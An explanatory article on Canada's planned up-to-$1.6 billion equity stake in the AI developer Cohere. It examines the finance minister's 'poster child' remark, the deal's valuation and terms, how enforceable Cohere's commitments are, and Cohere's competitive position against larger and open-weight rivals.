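# Champagne's "poster child" remark about Cohere and Canada's policy of taking stakes in AI companies

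## What Champagne said and what it referred to

On 2 November 2026 Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, called the Toronto AI developer Cohere "a poster child of what you want to do". Bloomberg journalist Brian Platt had asked him on stage at the Canadian Club of Ottawa whether the government was looking to take stakes in more companies. Four days earlier Prime Minister Mark Carney had committed up to $1.6 billion of public money to buying part of Cohere (amounts are in Canadian dollars unless marked US$).

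### The exchange in Ottawa

Riehl (2026) reported the conversation for BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, in *Finance Minister calls Cohere the “poster child” for government investment*. Champagne added that other countries had supported their own AI champions. He said Canada had "done it before" in strategic industry and that he saw the state "more involved in that". His reason was that in some key industries "scale matters, and you need to be there to support them", and he believed Cohere was one of the companies that could be a global champion.

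He did not name the next company or give a sum or timetable. He also gave no example of what Canada had done before. His claim that it had done this before is debatable, because Soltys (2026), in *Why Canada invested in Cohere*, calls public investments in private companies relatively novel in the country.

All the quotations come from this one BetaKit report. BetaKit ran its own photograph of the two men on stage, so it evidently had someone in the room. But Champagne was speaking off the cuff, and the site had to insert a word and a plural to make his sentences grammatical, so his exact phrasing should not be given much weight. Some of the stronger language is BetaKit's. Its editors put "poster child for government investment" in the headline, and BetaKit also wrote that the state might play a larger role in creating domestic "champions" and that Canada was open to repeating the Cohere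 deal. The paraphrase fairly reflects the general sense of his answer, but Champagne's adjective was "global". A domestic champion can do well on contracts from its own government, while a global one has to win customers abroad against much larger rivals.

In his answer, Champagne described the state as supporting companies that do the building themselves, and he did not call them "state-built" either. His colleague Mélanie Joly, the industry minister, had gone further a year earlier. Scott (2026), in *Why Canada’s Cohere stake has struck a nerve*, recalls her declaring, "We will build Cohere, and we will make it a Canadian champion."

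The finance department had announced the evening as a discussion of economic priorities and the government's growth agenda, one of two Canadian Club events that day, according to EconoTimes' *Canada Finance Minister to Outline Economic Priorities Before Budget* (2026). Champagne was touring to promote the federal budget, which he and Carney brought to the House of Commons three days later, on 5 November. AI was not the evening's topic, and Cohere came up in the published exchange because Platt asked about stakes. McIntyre (2026) reported in *Conservatives challenge Ottawa to justify its $1.6B Cohere investment* that the opposition Conservatives had also called on the government that day to release the terms of the deal.

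At breakfast in Toronto that morning, the minister had talked about small firms, a simpler tax code and a "productivity mega-deduction" that lets businesses write off the full value of an eligible investment in its first year, at an estimated cost of $36 billion over five years. The Canadian Press' *Ottawa targeting small business tax troubles in upcoming budget* (2026) reports that he did not answer directly when asked whether the budget would give details of a planned sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned fund that holds investments for the public). That evening, he told the Ottawa audience that Canadians should be as proud of the fund's investments as of the one in Cohere.

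### The ministers

Champagne is minister of finance and national revenue, responsible for the federal budget and the tax agency. He has sat in Parliament since 2015, according to the Empire Club of Canada's *Canada Strong for All* (2026). He was previously minister of innovation, science and industry. His view of equity stakes carries more weight than most of his colleagues' views because he presents the budget that has to pay for them.

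Carney, the Liberal prime minister, announced the Cohere investment himself. Evan Solomon is minister of artificial intelligence and digital innovation and is also responsible for the federal development agency for southern Ontario, where Cohere is based. Solomon had already answered Platt's question after the deal, when he told BetaKit that equity investments would not be a one-off. He pointed to a fund in the government's AI strategy, published earlier in 2026, that will take stakes in small and medium-sized companies. Champagne's remark was therefore news mainly because it showed that the finance minister agreed.

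Champagne had praised Cohere before. In December 2024 the government announced up to $240 million to help the company secure computing capacity in Canada. Department of Finance Canada's *Deputy Prime Minister announces $240 million for Cohere* (2024) quotes Champagne, then industry minister, as saying that "Canadian champions" that attract billions of dollars to build infrastructure were "a homerun" for putting policy into action. He used much the same vocabulary in 2026, but he was then defending a state that joins private investors as an owner, whereas in 2024 he had praised public money for attracting private capital.

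### Cohere and the October investment

Cohere, founded in Toronto in 2019, develops large language models, which are AI systems that learn from huge quantities of text and can then write, summarise, answer questions and operate other software. According to AFP's *Canada buying stake in AI firm Cohere to bolster tech sovereignty* (2026), it has tried to set itself apart from OpenAI and Anthropic by focusing on businesses and governments more than on consumer applications. To attract clients such as banks and ministries that want to control where their sensitive records are kept and who can see them, it offers private, customised installations. Aidan Gomez, one of the founders, is chief executive. *Ottawa investing up to $1.6B in Canadian AI company Cohere* (Karadeglija, 2026) notes that the company announced in April 2026 that it would merge with Aleph Alpha, a German AI developer.

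Carney announced the federal investment in Cohere in Montréal on 29 October, the day he welcomed European Union leaders there for a summit. The investment is up to $1.6 billion, which *Canada invests CAD1.6 billion in Cohere to build AI independence* (Chang, 2026) converts to about US$1.14 billion. Private investors are also taking part, including the American chip designer Nvidia, the Canadian telecoms company Bell and the German retail conglomerate Schwarz Group. The federal money is part of a financing round that Cohere says could reach $7 billion, according to *Ottawa's $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise* (Potter, 2026). Scott thinks the federal investment is probably the largest Ottawa has ever made in the equity of a single private technology company.

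Trinh (2026), in *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI*, treated the purchase as done. But the official announcement, Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), contains a commitment to invest in stages, with regular reports on whether Cohere is keeping its promises on jobs and spending in Canada. Trinh's headline was true for another reason, which is that BDC, Canada's state-owned development bank, already had a holding in Cohere. BDC's portfolio page for the company, *Cohere*, gives 2025 as the year of investment.

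### How a stake differs from a grant, a loan and a contract

An equity stake is part ownership of a company, held as shares that rise and fall in value with the company. Governments can also get money to a company in other ways, and politicians tend to call all of them "investments". Following one sum through each helps tell them apart.

Suppose a government has $100 million to spend on a company. If it makes a grant, the money does not come back, and the public benefits indirectly through jobs, taxes, research and perhaps a data centre. If it makes a loan, the company owes the sum plus interest and no more, however rich it becomes. If it signs a purchase contract, the government gets something it can use, such as software for its offices, and the company gets revenue and a reputable customer to cite when selling to others.

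An equity stake makes the government a part owner. If its $100 million buys a tenth of the company, and someone later buys the whole company for $3 billion, the government receives $300 million. It receives less if the company has since issued new shares to others, because the government then owns less than a tenth. Until a sale or a stock market listing, any gain exists only on paper. If the company fails, lenders have first claim on whatever is left, and shareholders usually get nothing. Shares may also carry votes or other rights over how managers run the company, depending on the kind of share and the contract.

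Ottawa had tried several of these routes with Cohere before October 2026. Ministers called the 2024 funding of $240 million an investment, and so did the Government of Canada (2025) when it finalised the money in March 2025 to support a $725 million computing project. But Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Grants and Contributions*, the federal register, lists the agreement, with a term that runs until April 2049. In Canadian usage, a contribution is money for an agreed purpose on agreed conditions. It can be repayable, but it does not in itself make the state a shareholder.

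Then in August 2025 the government signed a memorandum of understanding with Cohere. Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025) describes it as a way to help build the country's AI industry and the government's own internal AI services. The memorandum is not a purchase contract, though it suggests one may follow.

Carney's office calls the 2026 investment commercial and makes the usual argument for equity over subsidy, that Canada shares in the proceeds if Cohere grows. That is an advantage over a grant, which leaves any gain with the private owners. But the investment also exposes Canada to financial risk, which the government cannot easily judge as an ordinary investor would because it wants things from Cohere other than profit, such as a thousand Canadian jobs.

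### Champions and sovereignty

A national champion is a domestic company that a government deliberately helps to become a leading international competitor. The help may be money in any of the forms above, public contracts, or protection from foreign takeover. The essential step is that officials choose the company. Champagne's two appearances on 2 November illustrate the difference between this and support open to any eligible firm. Any firm that buys eligible equipment can use the mega-deduction, and he told the Toronto audience that it could help a local café buy a coffee machine. A government stake in Cohere would require officials to choose that company.

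Champagne justified choosing particular companies by saying that scale matters. He did not elaborate, but the familiar economic argument is that developing an advanced model costs a great deal before any customer pays, and a large company can spread that cost over far more sales than a small one can. A company that cannot raise enough money early may never grow large enough to support itself. Within days, critics questioned whether a government is any good at identifying the company that deserves this help.

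"Sovereign AI" broadly means AI that a country or organisation can run and control without depending on foreign suppliers, but people disagree about how much of the system has to be domestic. Under a loose definition, the customer only needs to control its own data. Carney's office mostly describes Cohere in these terms, saying that clients decide where sensitive information is stored, how the system uses it and who has access to it. A stricter definition requires a domestic company to develop the model, so that no foreign supplier can withdraw it or change its terms. The strictest also requires the data centres, chips and capital to be domestic.

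Cohere satisfies the first reading and has a good claim to the second, at least while it stays under Canadian control. It does not satisfy the third, because Canada has no factory that makes leading-edge processors, Nvidia and Schwarz are among Cohere's investors, and the merger with Aleph Alpha would give a second country an interest in the company. The investment is still useful if it reduces Canada's dependence, even where independence is out of reach. But readers can infer little from the word "sovereign" alone about how well a Canadian ministry using Cohere's software would be protected from decisions made abroad.

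The three politicians also defend the stake on different grounds. Champagne talks about scale, and Carney talks about choice and control over data. Solomon's main concern is to stop companies from leaving. He told Soltys in late November that it was his job to give them reasons to stay. They also discussed Taalas and Tenstorrent, two AI chip companies that Canada has lost to foreign buyers or to the United States. The day before the budget, Rieger (2026) noted in *What does a budget "about entrepreneurs" look like?* that Taalas, a Toronto start-up, had accepted a US$2.9 billion offer from the American chipmaker AMD.

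These arguments lead to the same conclusion about Cohere, but they could easily lead to different conclusions about the next company. The scale argument supports investing in firms that are already large. The sovereignty argument might support investing in a small supplier of something the government cannot safely buy abroad, even one with no prospect of leading a world market. Solomon's argument would direct money to whichever company is about to receive a foreign offer, when a stake is likely to be expensive.

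## The terms of the Cohere investment and what the stake is worth

Ottawa is buying into Cohere through the company's Series E, its fifth lettered round of selling shares to private investors. Cohere (2026) announced the round's "initial close" on 29 October, with a target of up to $7 billion. At a close, the investors who have agreed to terms sign their contracts, and a round can have several closes. So when Carney spoke in Montréal, Cohere had secured part of the $7 billion and was still trying to raise the rest.

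### The round and Ottawa's part in it

Schwarz Group is the lead investor. *‘Frontier fatalism’* (Dina, 2026) lists Bell Ventures, Bullhound Capital and the Government of Canada as new investors, and Inovia Capital, Nvidia and Prosperity7 Ventures (part of the Saudi oil company Aramco) as returning ones. Cohere calls the round the largest private financing by a Canadian technology company, which will be true if Cohere receives the money.

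A lead investor usually negotiates the price and main terms, and the others accept or decline them. The only public figure for Schwarz's investment is the US$600 million (about $840 million) it committed in April alongside the Aleph Alpha merger. Ottawa's maximum is nearly double that and would supply 23% of a full round, so the Canadian state could be the largest single investor in a round led by a German retailer. Sacra, a research firm that profiles private companies, describes the Schwarz money as "structured financing", a loose term for deals that mix features of loans and shares. How much of it is a loan matters to Canada, because lenders are repaid before shareholders.

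The Canada Development Investment Corporation negotiated the federal purchase, according to McIntyre. It is a Crown corporation, a company that the Canadian state owns and runs at some distance from ministers. Carney's office did not say how many instalments there are, when they are due, or what Cohere has to do to receive each one.

Carney spoke as if the purchase were complete, telling the Montréal audience, "And now, Canada has a stake in it" (McLauchlan, 2026, *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere*). But his office's written release that day called the investment "planned".

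Cohere would not say how much of the $7 billion investors had committed. Its chief financial officer, Francois Chadwick, told Bloomberg that the first close included "most of it", which should mean at least $3.5 billion. He was referring to the whole round, and he did not say that Ottawa had made a first payment. Based on the published evidence, Canada had promised by December 2026 to buy up to $1.6 billion of shares, but people outside the deal could not tell how many it already held.

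### How much of Cohere $1.6 billion buys

A valuation is what investors think a whole company is worth. The pre-money valuation is the company's value before a new investment, and the post-money valuation adds the cash invested. An investor's percentage stake is the amount it invests divided by the post-money valuation. If an investor puts $10 into a company worth $90, the company is then worth $100 and the investor owns 10% of it.

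Cohere advertised a valuation of $35.7 billion without specifying whether it was pre-money or post-money. If it is post-money, $1.6 billion buys 4.5% of the company. If it is pre-money, a full round would bring the valuation to $42.7 billion, and the same sum would buy 3.7%.

The Chinese financial news service Cailian (财联社) reports in *英伟达站台参投，加拿大AI新贵估值突破200亿美元* (2026) that, according to Chadwick, investors had valued Cohere at US$20.5 billion before the new money, in a round of up to US$5 billion. A full round would bring the valuation to US$25.5 billion, or about $35.8 billion at the exchange rate implied by the usual conversion of Ottawa's $1.6 billion to US$1.14 billion. That matches Cohere's figure of $35.7 billion within rounding, so Cohere's figure is the post-money valuation of a full round, and 4.5% is the better estimate of Canada's share.

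It is still only an estimate, because Cohere may raise less than $7 billion. The technology site Zhidongxi (智东西) likewise says in *拟融资334亿！英伟达投的大模型独角兽又融资，冲击加拿大史上最大单轮融资纪录* (2026) that Cohere reaches $35.7 billion only if it meets its target. The pre-money value is about $28.7 billion. If Cohere raised only $5 billion, including all the federal money, it would be worth $33.7 billion and Canada would own slightly more of it, 4.7%. If everyone else paid in full and Ottawa paid only half of its maximum, Canada would own about 2.3%.

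Those figures assume that Canada pays the same price per share at every stage, which the government has not confirmed. Cohere was still completing its purchase of Aleph Alpha at the end of October. If it pays Aleph Alpha's owners in shares not counted in the valuation, every other shareholder's percentage will fall.

### When Canada would get its money back

Cohere will probably need to sell more shares, as it did in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Each sale of new shares to others would dilute Canada's stake, meaning Canada would own a smaller percentage of the company. If later sales diluted the stake by a fifth, from 4.5% to about 3.6%, Cohere would have to be worth about $44.6 billion for the stake to be worth $1.6 billion. That is a quarter more than the October valuation.

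That threshold is easier to reach than it looks, because new shareholders pay for their shares. If they bought 20% of Cohere at the October share price, they would pay about $8.9 billion, which would raise the company's value from $35.7 billion to $44.6 billion. Canada breaks even when the share price returns to what it paid. Dilution hurts Canada when Cohere issues shares for less than that, for example in a later round at a lower valuation or as staff pay.

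The government also has to finance the purchase. If it borrowed the full $1.6 billion at an assumed 3.5% a year and held the shares for five years, it would need about $1.9 billion to repay the principal and interest. With the same dilution, Cohere would have to be worth about $53 billion.

All of this assumes Canada holds ordinary shares, whose owners divide whatever is left after a company has met its other obligations. Venture capital investors normally buy preferred shares instead. With the most common kind, if someone buys the company, the investor can either take back the sum it invested before ordinary shareholders receive anything or convert its shares into ordinary ones and take its percentage of the price, whichever is larger.

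The difference is large if Cohere sells for a low price and disappears if the price is high. The table assumes that Canada has paid in full and owns 4.5%, that Cohere has no debts, and that no later investors have joined. The middle column also assumes that everyone holds ordinary shares.

| Price a buyer pays for Cohere | Canada receives with ordinary shares | Canada receives with preferred shares |
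|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $0.45 billion | $1.6 billion |
| $20 billion | $0.9 billion | $1.6 billion |
| $35.7 billion | $1.6 billion | $1.6 billion |
| $60 billion | $2.7 billion | $2.7 billion |

The last column holds only if the sale price is high enough to repay all the investors with the same right. The Logic, the Canadian business news site McIntyre writes for, put Cohere's total fundraising at about US$1.5 billion in August 2025, and the company added US$100 million the next month. A full Series E would bring the total to roughly $9.2 billion in Canadian dollars. If every investor holds preferred shares of equal rank, Canada recovers its $1.6 billion in any sale above about $9.2 billion. If later investors put in another $8.9 billion on the same terms, the threshold rises to around $18 billion, still far below $44.6 billion.

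Preferred shares would protect Canada less if other investors ranked ahead of it. They also usually convert into ordinary shares when a company lists on a stock market, so Canada could lose money in a disappointing listing even if it would have avoided a loss in a sale at the same price. If Canada holds ordinary shares while the private investors hold preferred ones, it would do worse in a sale at a low price than the middle column shows. Carney said Canada is investing on a "commercial basis", which suggests its terms resemble those of the private investors, but he did not say they are the same.

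### A price from before the sell-off

Investors valued Cohere at US$7 billion in September 2025 and valued the existing business at US$20.5 billion a year later, 2.9 times as much. Zhidongxi calculates a 3.6-fold increase, from $9.8 billion to $35.7 billion, but the second figure includes up to $7 billion of cash that the new investors are adding. Even the 2.9-fold increase slightly exceeds the growth in Cohere's annual recurring revenue (its yearly income from continuing contracts), which the company says rose by more than 165%, to about 2.65 times its earlier level.

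The price also seems to have been set before the market turned. McLauchlan recalls a *Globe and Mail* report in September that Cohere was in talks to raise between US$2 billion and US$3 billion, partly from the Canadian government, at a valuation of US$20 billion. By the end of October the target had grown to US$5 billion, but the valuation had hardly changed.

A week after Carney's announcement, on the day of the federal budget, the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%. That left it about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). The main American index of chip stocks did worse, losing a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported in December.

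Cohere's shares don't trade on an exchange, so they have no daily market price. Because the company sells software to banks, its shares won't necessarily move with those of chip makers. But if they also lost a quarter of their value, a $1.6 billion holding would be worth $1.2 billion.

Canada's exposure to a fall like that depends on the terms of the instalments, which the phrase "up to $1.6 billion" doesn't specify. If Canada has promised to buy every instalment at the October price, it could end up paying more than new investors would. If it can stop buying, or if the price is reset each time, the instalments protect taxpayers as well as encouraging Cohere to keep its promises.

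### Cohere's commitments and how enforceable they look

Prime Minister of Canada lists five things that Cohere will do as part of the deal:

- add 1,000 or more well-paid technical jobs in Canada by 2030;
- commit $1.7 billion or more to extra Canadian computing capacity by the same year;
- stay incorporated and headquartered in Canada;
- put money into Canadian research partnerships and create openings for students and new graduates;
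- keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a federal body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

The jobs are the easiest promise to count, and a substantial one for a company that had 450 employees in total in August 2025, according to The Logic. But the government has not published the starting number or said whether Cohere can count staff gained by buying another Canadian company, or must subtract Canadian jobs it cuts. A good contract would settle these points. As published, the promise would also allow Cohere to reach the target in 2030 and lay people off the following year.

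The computing commitment exceeds the federal investment by $100 million, and an auditor could check it against contracts and invoices. But Cohere might satisfy the word "commit" by signing a long lease on someone else's data centre, with most of the payments falling after 2030. The federal register describes the company's 2025 computing project in similar terms, with Cohere as the anchor for a data centre that another firm would invest in. A lease would still bring computing capacity to Canada, though Cohere would not own it. Trinh reports that Cohere has a bigger plan, to put $4 billion into research and infrastructure by the end of 2031. That figure is not on the government's list, so Cohere could abandon the plan without breaking any of the five commitments.

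Anyone can check where a company is incorporated, so a breach of that promise would be obvious. The headquarters promise is harder to check, since a firm can keep its official head office in Toronto while its senior managers and best researchers work elsewhere. More importantly, neither promise stops a foreign takeover. An American company could buy every share in Cohere and leave it incorporated in Canada with its headquarters in Toronto. To prevent that through the deal itself, Ottawa would need a contractual right to block a sale, and it has not said whether it has one.

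The commitments on research and the AI Safety Institute include no amounts or dates. One modest scholarship programme might be enough to meet the promise to students. The commitment to "keep working" with the institute requires Cohere to continue what it already does. The published wording does not require it to hand over new models for testing before release.

Ottawa's clearest way to enforce the terms is to withhold the next payment. But both numerical targets fall due in 2030, so if the last instalment goes out in 2028, the government will have nothing left to withhold when it finds out whether Cohere has met them. Withholding money would also hurt a company that Canada partly owns, so officials would have a financial reason to be lenient.

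Investors can negotiate stronger remedies, such as the right to sell their shares back to the company at a fixed price or to receive extra shares for every missed target. The right to sell shares back depends on Cohere having the cash to buy them, so it would be worth least if the company were failing. Carney's office says the staged approach will hold the company accountable, but the only mechanism it describes is regular reporting, and it does not say whether the reports will be public.

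### What Ottawa has not disclosed

On 2 November McIntyre reported that Conservative MPs wanted to know how large Canada's stake was, what influence it would bring and what guarantees backed Cohere's promises. One of them, Adam Chambers, called the investment good news for Cohere but said he needed more information to judge whether it was a good deal for taxpayers. He also doubted that Cohere needed the government as a shareholder.

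Leslyn Lewis, the party's critic for AI and digital government, posted a longer list of questions on X. She asked how much of Cohere Canadians would own, what say they would have in its direction, and what guarantees would keep its technology and operations in Canada. She also asked what would happen if someone bought the company or it failed to meet its commitments.

Canada Development Investment Corporation declined to disclose the terms. The government's public case for the investment had not changed since the announcement.

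Arithmetic gives an approximate answer to Lewis's question about ownership but not to the others, because a 4.5% holding with ordinary voting rights would rarely decide anything. Any real influence would have to come from special rights, such as a board seat or a veto over moving the headquarters. The government has not said whether it has any of these rights, and it has not disclosed the class of its shares or the remedies for a broken promise. The public therefore cannot tell whether Canada is a passive investor or has the power to block a sale of the company.

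Some secrecy was arguably reasonable while Cohere was still raising money, because other investors might demand any special rights they saw Canada had obtained. But that argument weakens once the round is complete, and it applies to some terms more than others. Cohere had already publicised its valuation, so confirming Canada's percentage would reveal little. A competitor would probably gain little from learning whether a federal official sits on the board, but Parliament needs to know that to judge what the money bought.

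### The public money already in Cohere

The October commitment would add to federal money that Cohere had already received or been promised. The largest sum is the 2025 contribution of up to $240 million, which covers a third of the cost of the computing project it supports. The Government of Canada describes it as the first award from the AI Compute Challenge, a programme of up to $700 million for Canadian data centres, so Cohere's award accounts for about a third of that budget.

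The register entry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Advancing state-of-the-art Enterprise Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models with Compute Infrastructure*, classifies the money as "partially conditionally repayable". Cohere may therefore have to repay some of it, but the entry doesn't specify how much or under what conditions.

BDC, the development bank, bought shares instead. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia-Backed Cohere Valued at $7 Billion as Capital Flows In* (2025) reports that BDC and Nexxus Capital Management together committed US$100 million in September 2025, but does not separate their contributions. At the US$7 billion valuation, that bought about 1.4% of Cohere, which a full Series E would dilute to less than 1.2%. BDC's own stake is smaller. On paper, BDC's shares could have nearly tripled in value within 13 months, although Cohere may have issued more shares in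 the meantime.

Hemmadi (2025), in *Cohere raises another US$100M as BDC joins backers*, names two more federal institutions that were already investors: Export Development Canada, the state's lender and insurer for exporters, and the Public Sector Pension Investment Board (PSP Investments). Komo, an online aggregator and therefore a weak source, dates the export agency's purchase to July 2024. PSP Investments also bought in 2024, according to University of Toronto's *Nvidia, Salesforce double down on Canadian AI startup Cohere*, which relies on an anonymous source. BetaKit's *Cohere secures $500 million USD at $6.8-billion valuation* lists PSP Investments again among the investors of August 2025.

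PSP Investments should be counted separately from the rest because its job is to earn a return on the pension money it manages for federal public servants, the armed forces and the national police. Its purchases show that a professional investor with no mandate to build national champions found Cohere attractive at about a third of the October 2026 price, but not that it would pay the new price.

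The 2025 contribution and the maximum federal investment total $1.84 billion. BDC's purchase could add at most about $140 million, bringing the total to just under $2 billion. Most of that was promised in October 2026 and has not necessarily been paid. The full federal commitment to Cohere is higher by an unknown sum, because reports of the earlier rounds give no amounts for Export Development Canada or PSP Investments.

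## Whether Cohere can become a global champion

Cohere is growing quickly, and by 2025 it was earning most of its revenue outside Canada. But OpenAI and Anthropic are far larger and growing faster. If Cohere becomes a global champion, it will probably do so as a specialist supplier to customers who cannot or will not send their data to those two companies.

### Revenue, customers and costs

Cohere announced that its recurring revenue grew by over 165% in the year to the end of September, but it did not give a total. Sacra's *Cohere at $150M ARR* estimates recurring revenue at US$150 million in October 2025, and 165% growth from there would bring it to roughly US$400 million.

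If that is right, growth has slowed. BetaKit's *Cohere reportedly soars past revenue target, with $240-million USD ARR* describes an investor memo, obtained by CNBC, that reported recurring revenue of US$240 million in 2025 and quarterly growth above 50% throughout the year. Growing from US$240 million to US$400 million in nine months takes only about 18% a quarter. That would be strong growth for most software companies, but investors have just valued Cohere at roughly 50 times its revenue.

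Cohere is falling further behind the leading AI companies. In July 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic had annualised revenue of US$13 billion and US$5 billion, according to Sacra. A year later their combined figure was US$100 billion, by Benjamin Todd's count in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Their revenue grew more than fivefold in about the time Cohere's grew less than threefold, and it is now about 250 times Cohere's.

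A full Series E would bring Cohere's total fundraising to about US$6.6 billion, but its valuation will be about a seventh of the US$183 billion at which investors valued Anthropic in September 2025. Trinh quotes Gomez as saying that Canada now has "the largest AI company outside the United States and China". Gomez did not say by what measure, and the claim could be true even if Cohere is far behind the leaders.

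The customer numbers are harder to interpret. Cohere says it has 300 customers, twenty times as many as a year earlier, which implies it had 15 then. Its revenue then was US$150 million, so each customer would have paid an average of US$10 million a year, and the average would since have fallen to about US$1.3 million. Either most of the new contracts are small or Cohere has changed what it counts as a customer. OpenAI claimed more than a million business customers in late 2025 and Anthropic more than 300,000, according to Newsfilter, but those totals can include five-person firms with a subscription. Cohere's list includes the banks RBC and TD, the Japanese technology company Fujitsu and the German submarine maker TKMS.

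Some of these customers are also shareholders. Bell's venture arm joined the October round, and Fujitsu invested earlier. Their contracts may be sensible purchases, but they are weaker evidence of demand than sales to companies with no stake in Cohere. The spread of sales across countries is more encouraging. Sacra estimates that the United States' share of Cohere's revenue fell from about 85% to 55% in under a year as the company grew through partners such as Fujitsu and South Korea's LG.

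As a private company, Cohere does not publish accounts, so outsiders know much more about its sales than its losses. The investor memo gave an average gross margin of 70%, meaning that Cohere kept 70 cents of each dollar of revenue after the direct cost of serving customers. That money has to pay for research, training new models, sales staff and everything else. On revenue of US$400 million, it would come to US$280 million a year. Cohere has also promised to spend $1.7 billion on Canadian computing by 2030. Spread evenly over four years, that would cost about US$300 million a year, which could use up all of its present gross profit.

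So Cohere has to grow several times larger or keep raising money. In November, Riehl (2026) raised the possibility that it would go public, in *Anthropic tested the market. Will Cohere follow?* Cohere would then at least have to publish audited accounts, from which Canadians would learn far more about their investment than Ottawa has told them.

### Selling software that customers run themselves

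Suppose an employee at a bank with a private Cohere installation wants to know whether a client's insurance policy covers flood damage. Cohere's Parse model turns scanned documents into text. Another model, Embed, converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. The system converts the question the same way and finds the passages with the most similar lists. Rerank then sorts those passages by relevance, and Command, Cohere's main language model, writes an answer from the most relevant few.

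North, the company's main product, gives users one interface to these models and lets the models carry out multi-step tasks, such as finding a file, drafting a letter and updating a record. The bank can install all this on its own servers or in an isolated part of a cloud provider's data centre. Because customers often supply the hardware, Cohere avoids much of the cost of running its models. It told investors that this "capital-efficient model" distinguishes it from its rivals, according to Newsfilter.

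It also gives Cohere a reason to keep its models small, because a customer that has to buy its own chips will care a great deal about how many the model needs. Answering the flood question doesn't require a brilliant model, because the answer is already in the policy. The difficult part is finding the right clause without showing the employee files she has no permission to read. If the law or the bank's own rules forbid sending those files abroad, the bank can't use even the best model unless its developer will also install it privately.

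But North pushes Cohere towards agents, where model quality matters more. A small difference in quality that hardly matters in a search tool can decide whether an agent is worth using. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish about two-thirds of such tasks correctly, while one that is right 99.5% of the time will finish about nine in ten.

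General leaderboards mostly test hard reasoning and coding, so they don't show whether Cohere's models are good enough. A bank would want to know how often the right clause appears among the top results when it searches its own files, and how often North finishes a job without help. Cohere advertises its newest ranking model, Rerank 5, as offering "sharper search, fewer tokens" (tokens are the pieces of text a model processes, and customers usually pay by the token). To check that claim, a buyer would need an independent trial against rival systems on the same documents.

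Cohere is also trying to adapt its products to particular industries. Joelle Pineau, its chief AI officer and a former head of AI research at Meta, sees openings in German manufacturing and biotechnology, according to The Logic. This is a sensible way for a small company to compete, since a much larger one may not bother to learn how a certain kind of factory keeps its records. It also makes growth slower and more dependent on people, because each industry needs its own specialists.

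### Competition from free models

A bank that wants AI on its own servers doesn't have to buy it from Cohere. Many developers publish their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. The bank's data stays just as private, and although the bank pays for machines and staff, the model is often free.

American firms including Airbnb and DoorDash have already adopted downloadable Chinese models because they are cheap, adaptable and good, according to a congressional report that The Record covered in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Canadian ministries might reject a Chinese model on security grounds, but they would find it harder to object to Large 4, a trillion-parameter model whose weights the French developer Mistral released in late October.

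Cohere's response is partly about trust. Its *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* warns that an untrusted model can leak data even when a customer hosts it. Model weights cannot send data by themselves, but a model connected to email or the web could put confidential information into a message or a search request. This risk is real, though Cohere has an obvious interest in publicising it. Customers can reduce the risk by restricting what the model can contact.

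Cohere doesn't oppose downloadable models in general. In July it signed a letter from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, supporting them (Nichols, 2026, *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*). Its better answer to competition from these models is North, because many organisations would rather pay someone to connect a model to their systems, manage permissions and provide support when it breaks. But those customers are mostly paying for software and service, which consulting firms or cloud companies can also offer around a free model.

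### The combination with Aleph Alpha

Aleph Alpha, based in Heidelberg, once had a reputation as Germany's answer to OpenAI. Mukherjee and Pasquini (2026) reported for Reuters that it had given up developing large language models in favour of specialised business applications by the time Cohere agreed to buy it in April. Cohere is therefore gaining staff, experience with German public bodies and a close relationship with Schwarz Group, rather than a second strong model.

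Cohere and Aleph Alpha did not disclose a price for their merger. The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin* reports that Cohere's existing shareholders were to own about 90% of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10%. It also cites a combined value of roughly US$20 billion from the German newspaper Handelsblatt, which would make Aleph Alpha worth about US$2 billion. The combined value is almost the same as Cohere's US$20.5 billion pre-money valuation in October, which suggests that the October valuation already included Aleph Alpha. If it did not, the merger could cut Canada's estimated 4.5% stake to about 4%.

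The two companies signed a definitive agreement on 16 September. Cohere said the merged business would have more than 1,000 employees, headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, and a research centre in Heidelberg. Aleph Alpha's co-chief executive, Ilhan Scheer, would become chief operating officer once the deal closed, but it still needed final regulatory approval. A German report on 26 November described the merger as agreed, without saying it was complete.

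The second headquarters gives senior staff an obvious place to move without Cohere breaking its promise to Ottawa.

Schwarz, which owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland, has several roles in the deal. It was a major shareholder in Aleph Alpha, it leads Cohere's new round, and it uses Aleph Alpha's tools across its operations. Cohere also plans to sell a sovereign AI service through StackIt, Schwarz's cloud business. This gives Cohere a large customer and a European data centre operator from the start. But as a supplier, Schwarz could gain from terms that hurt Cohere's other shareholders, such as a high price for server space. Once it exchanges its Aleph Alpha shares, it may own as much of Cohere as Canada does.

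The German government also wants a stake in Cohere, for a symbolic one euro. Knauth (2026), in *Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation*, reports that the finance ministry has approved the purchase, which comes with extensive special rights. Germany's digital ministry says these include guarantees about how the company is run, and that Cohere must protect jobs, research and investment in Germany. The government is also considering a larger stake. Canada has not disclosed any such rights for its $1.6 billion. The German example shows that a government can obtain them without spending much, at least when a company needs its goodwill. Germany's terms also mean that the two governments may one day compete for the same research jobs.

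The potential market is large if the sellers' numbers are right. Schwarz Digits' *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to Form Global AI Powerhouse* cites a McKinsey projection that sovereign AI will account for nearly US$600 billion of an annual AI market of more than US$1 trillion. One per cent of that would be 15 times Cohere's present revenue. But such forecasts depend on what counts as sovereign, and many buyers may decide that a Canadian supplier does not qualify.

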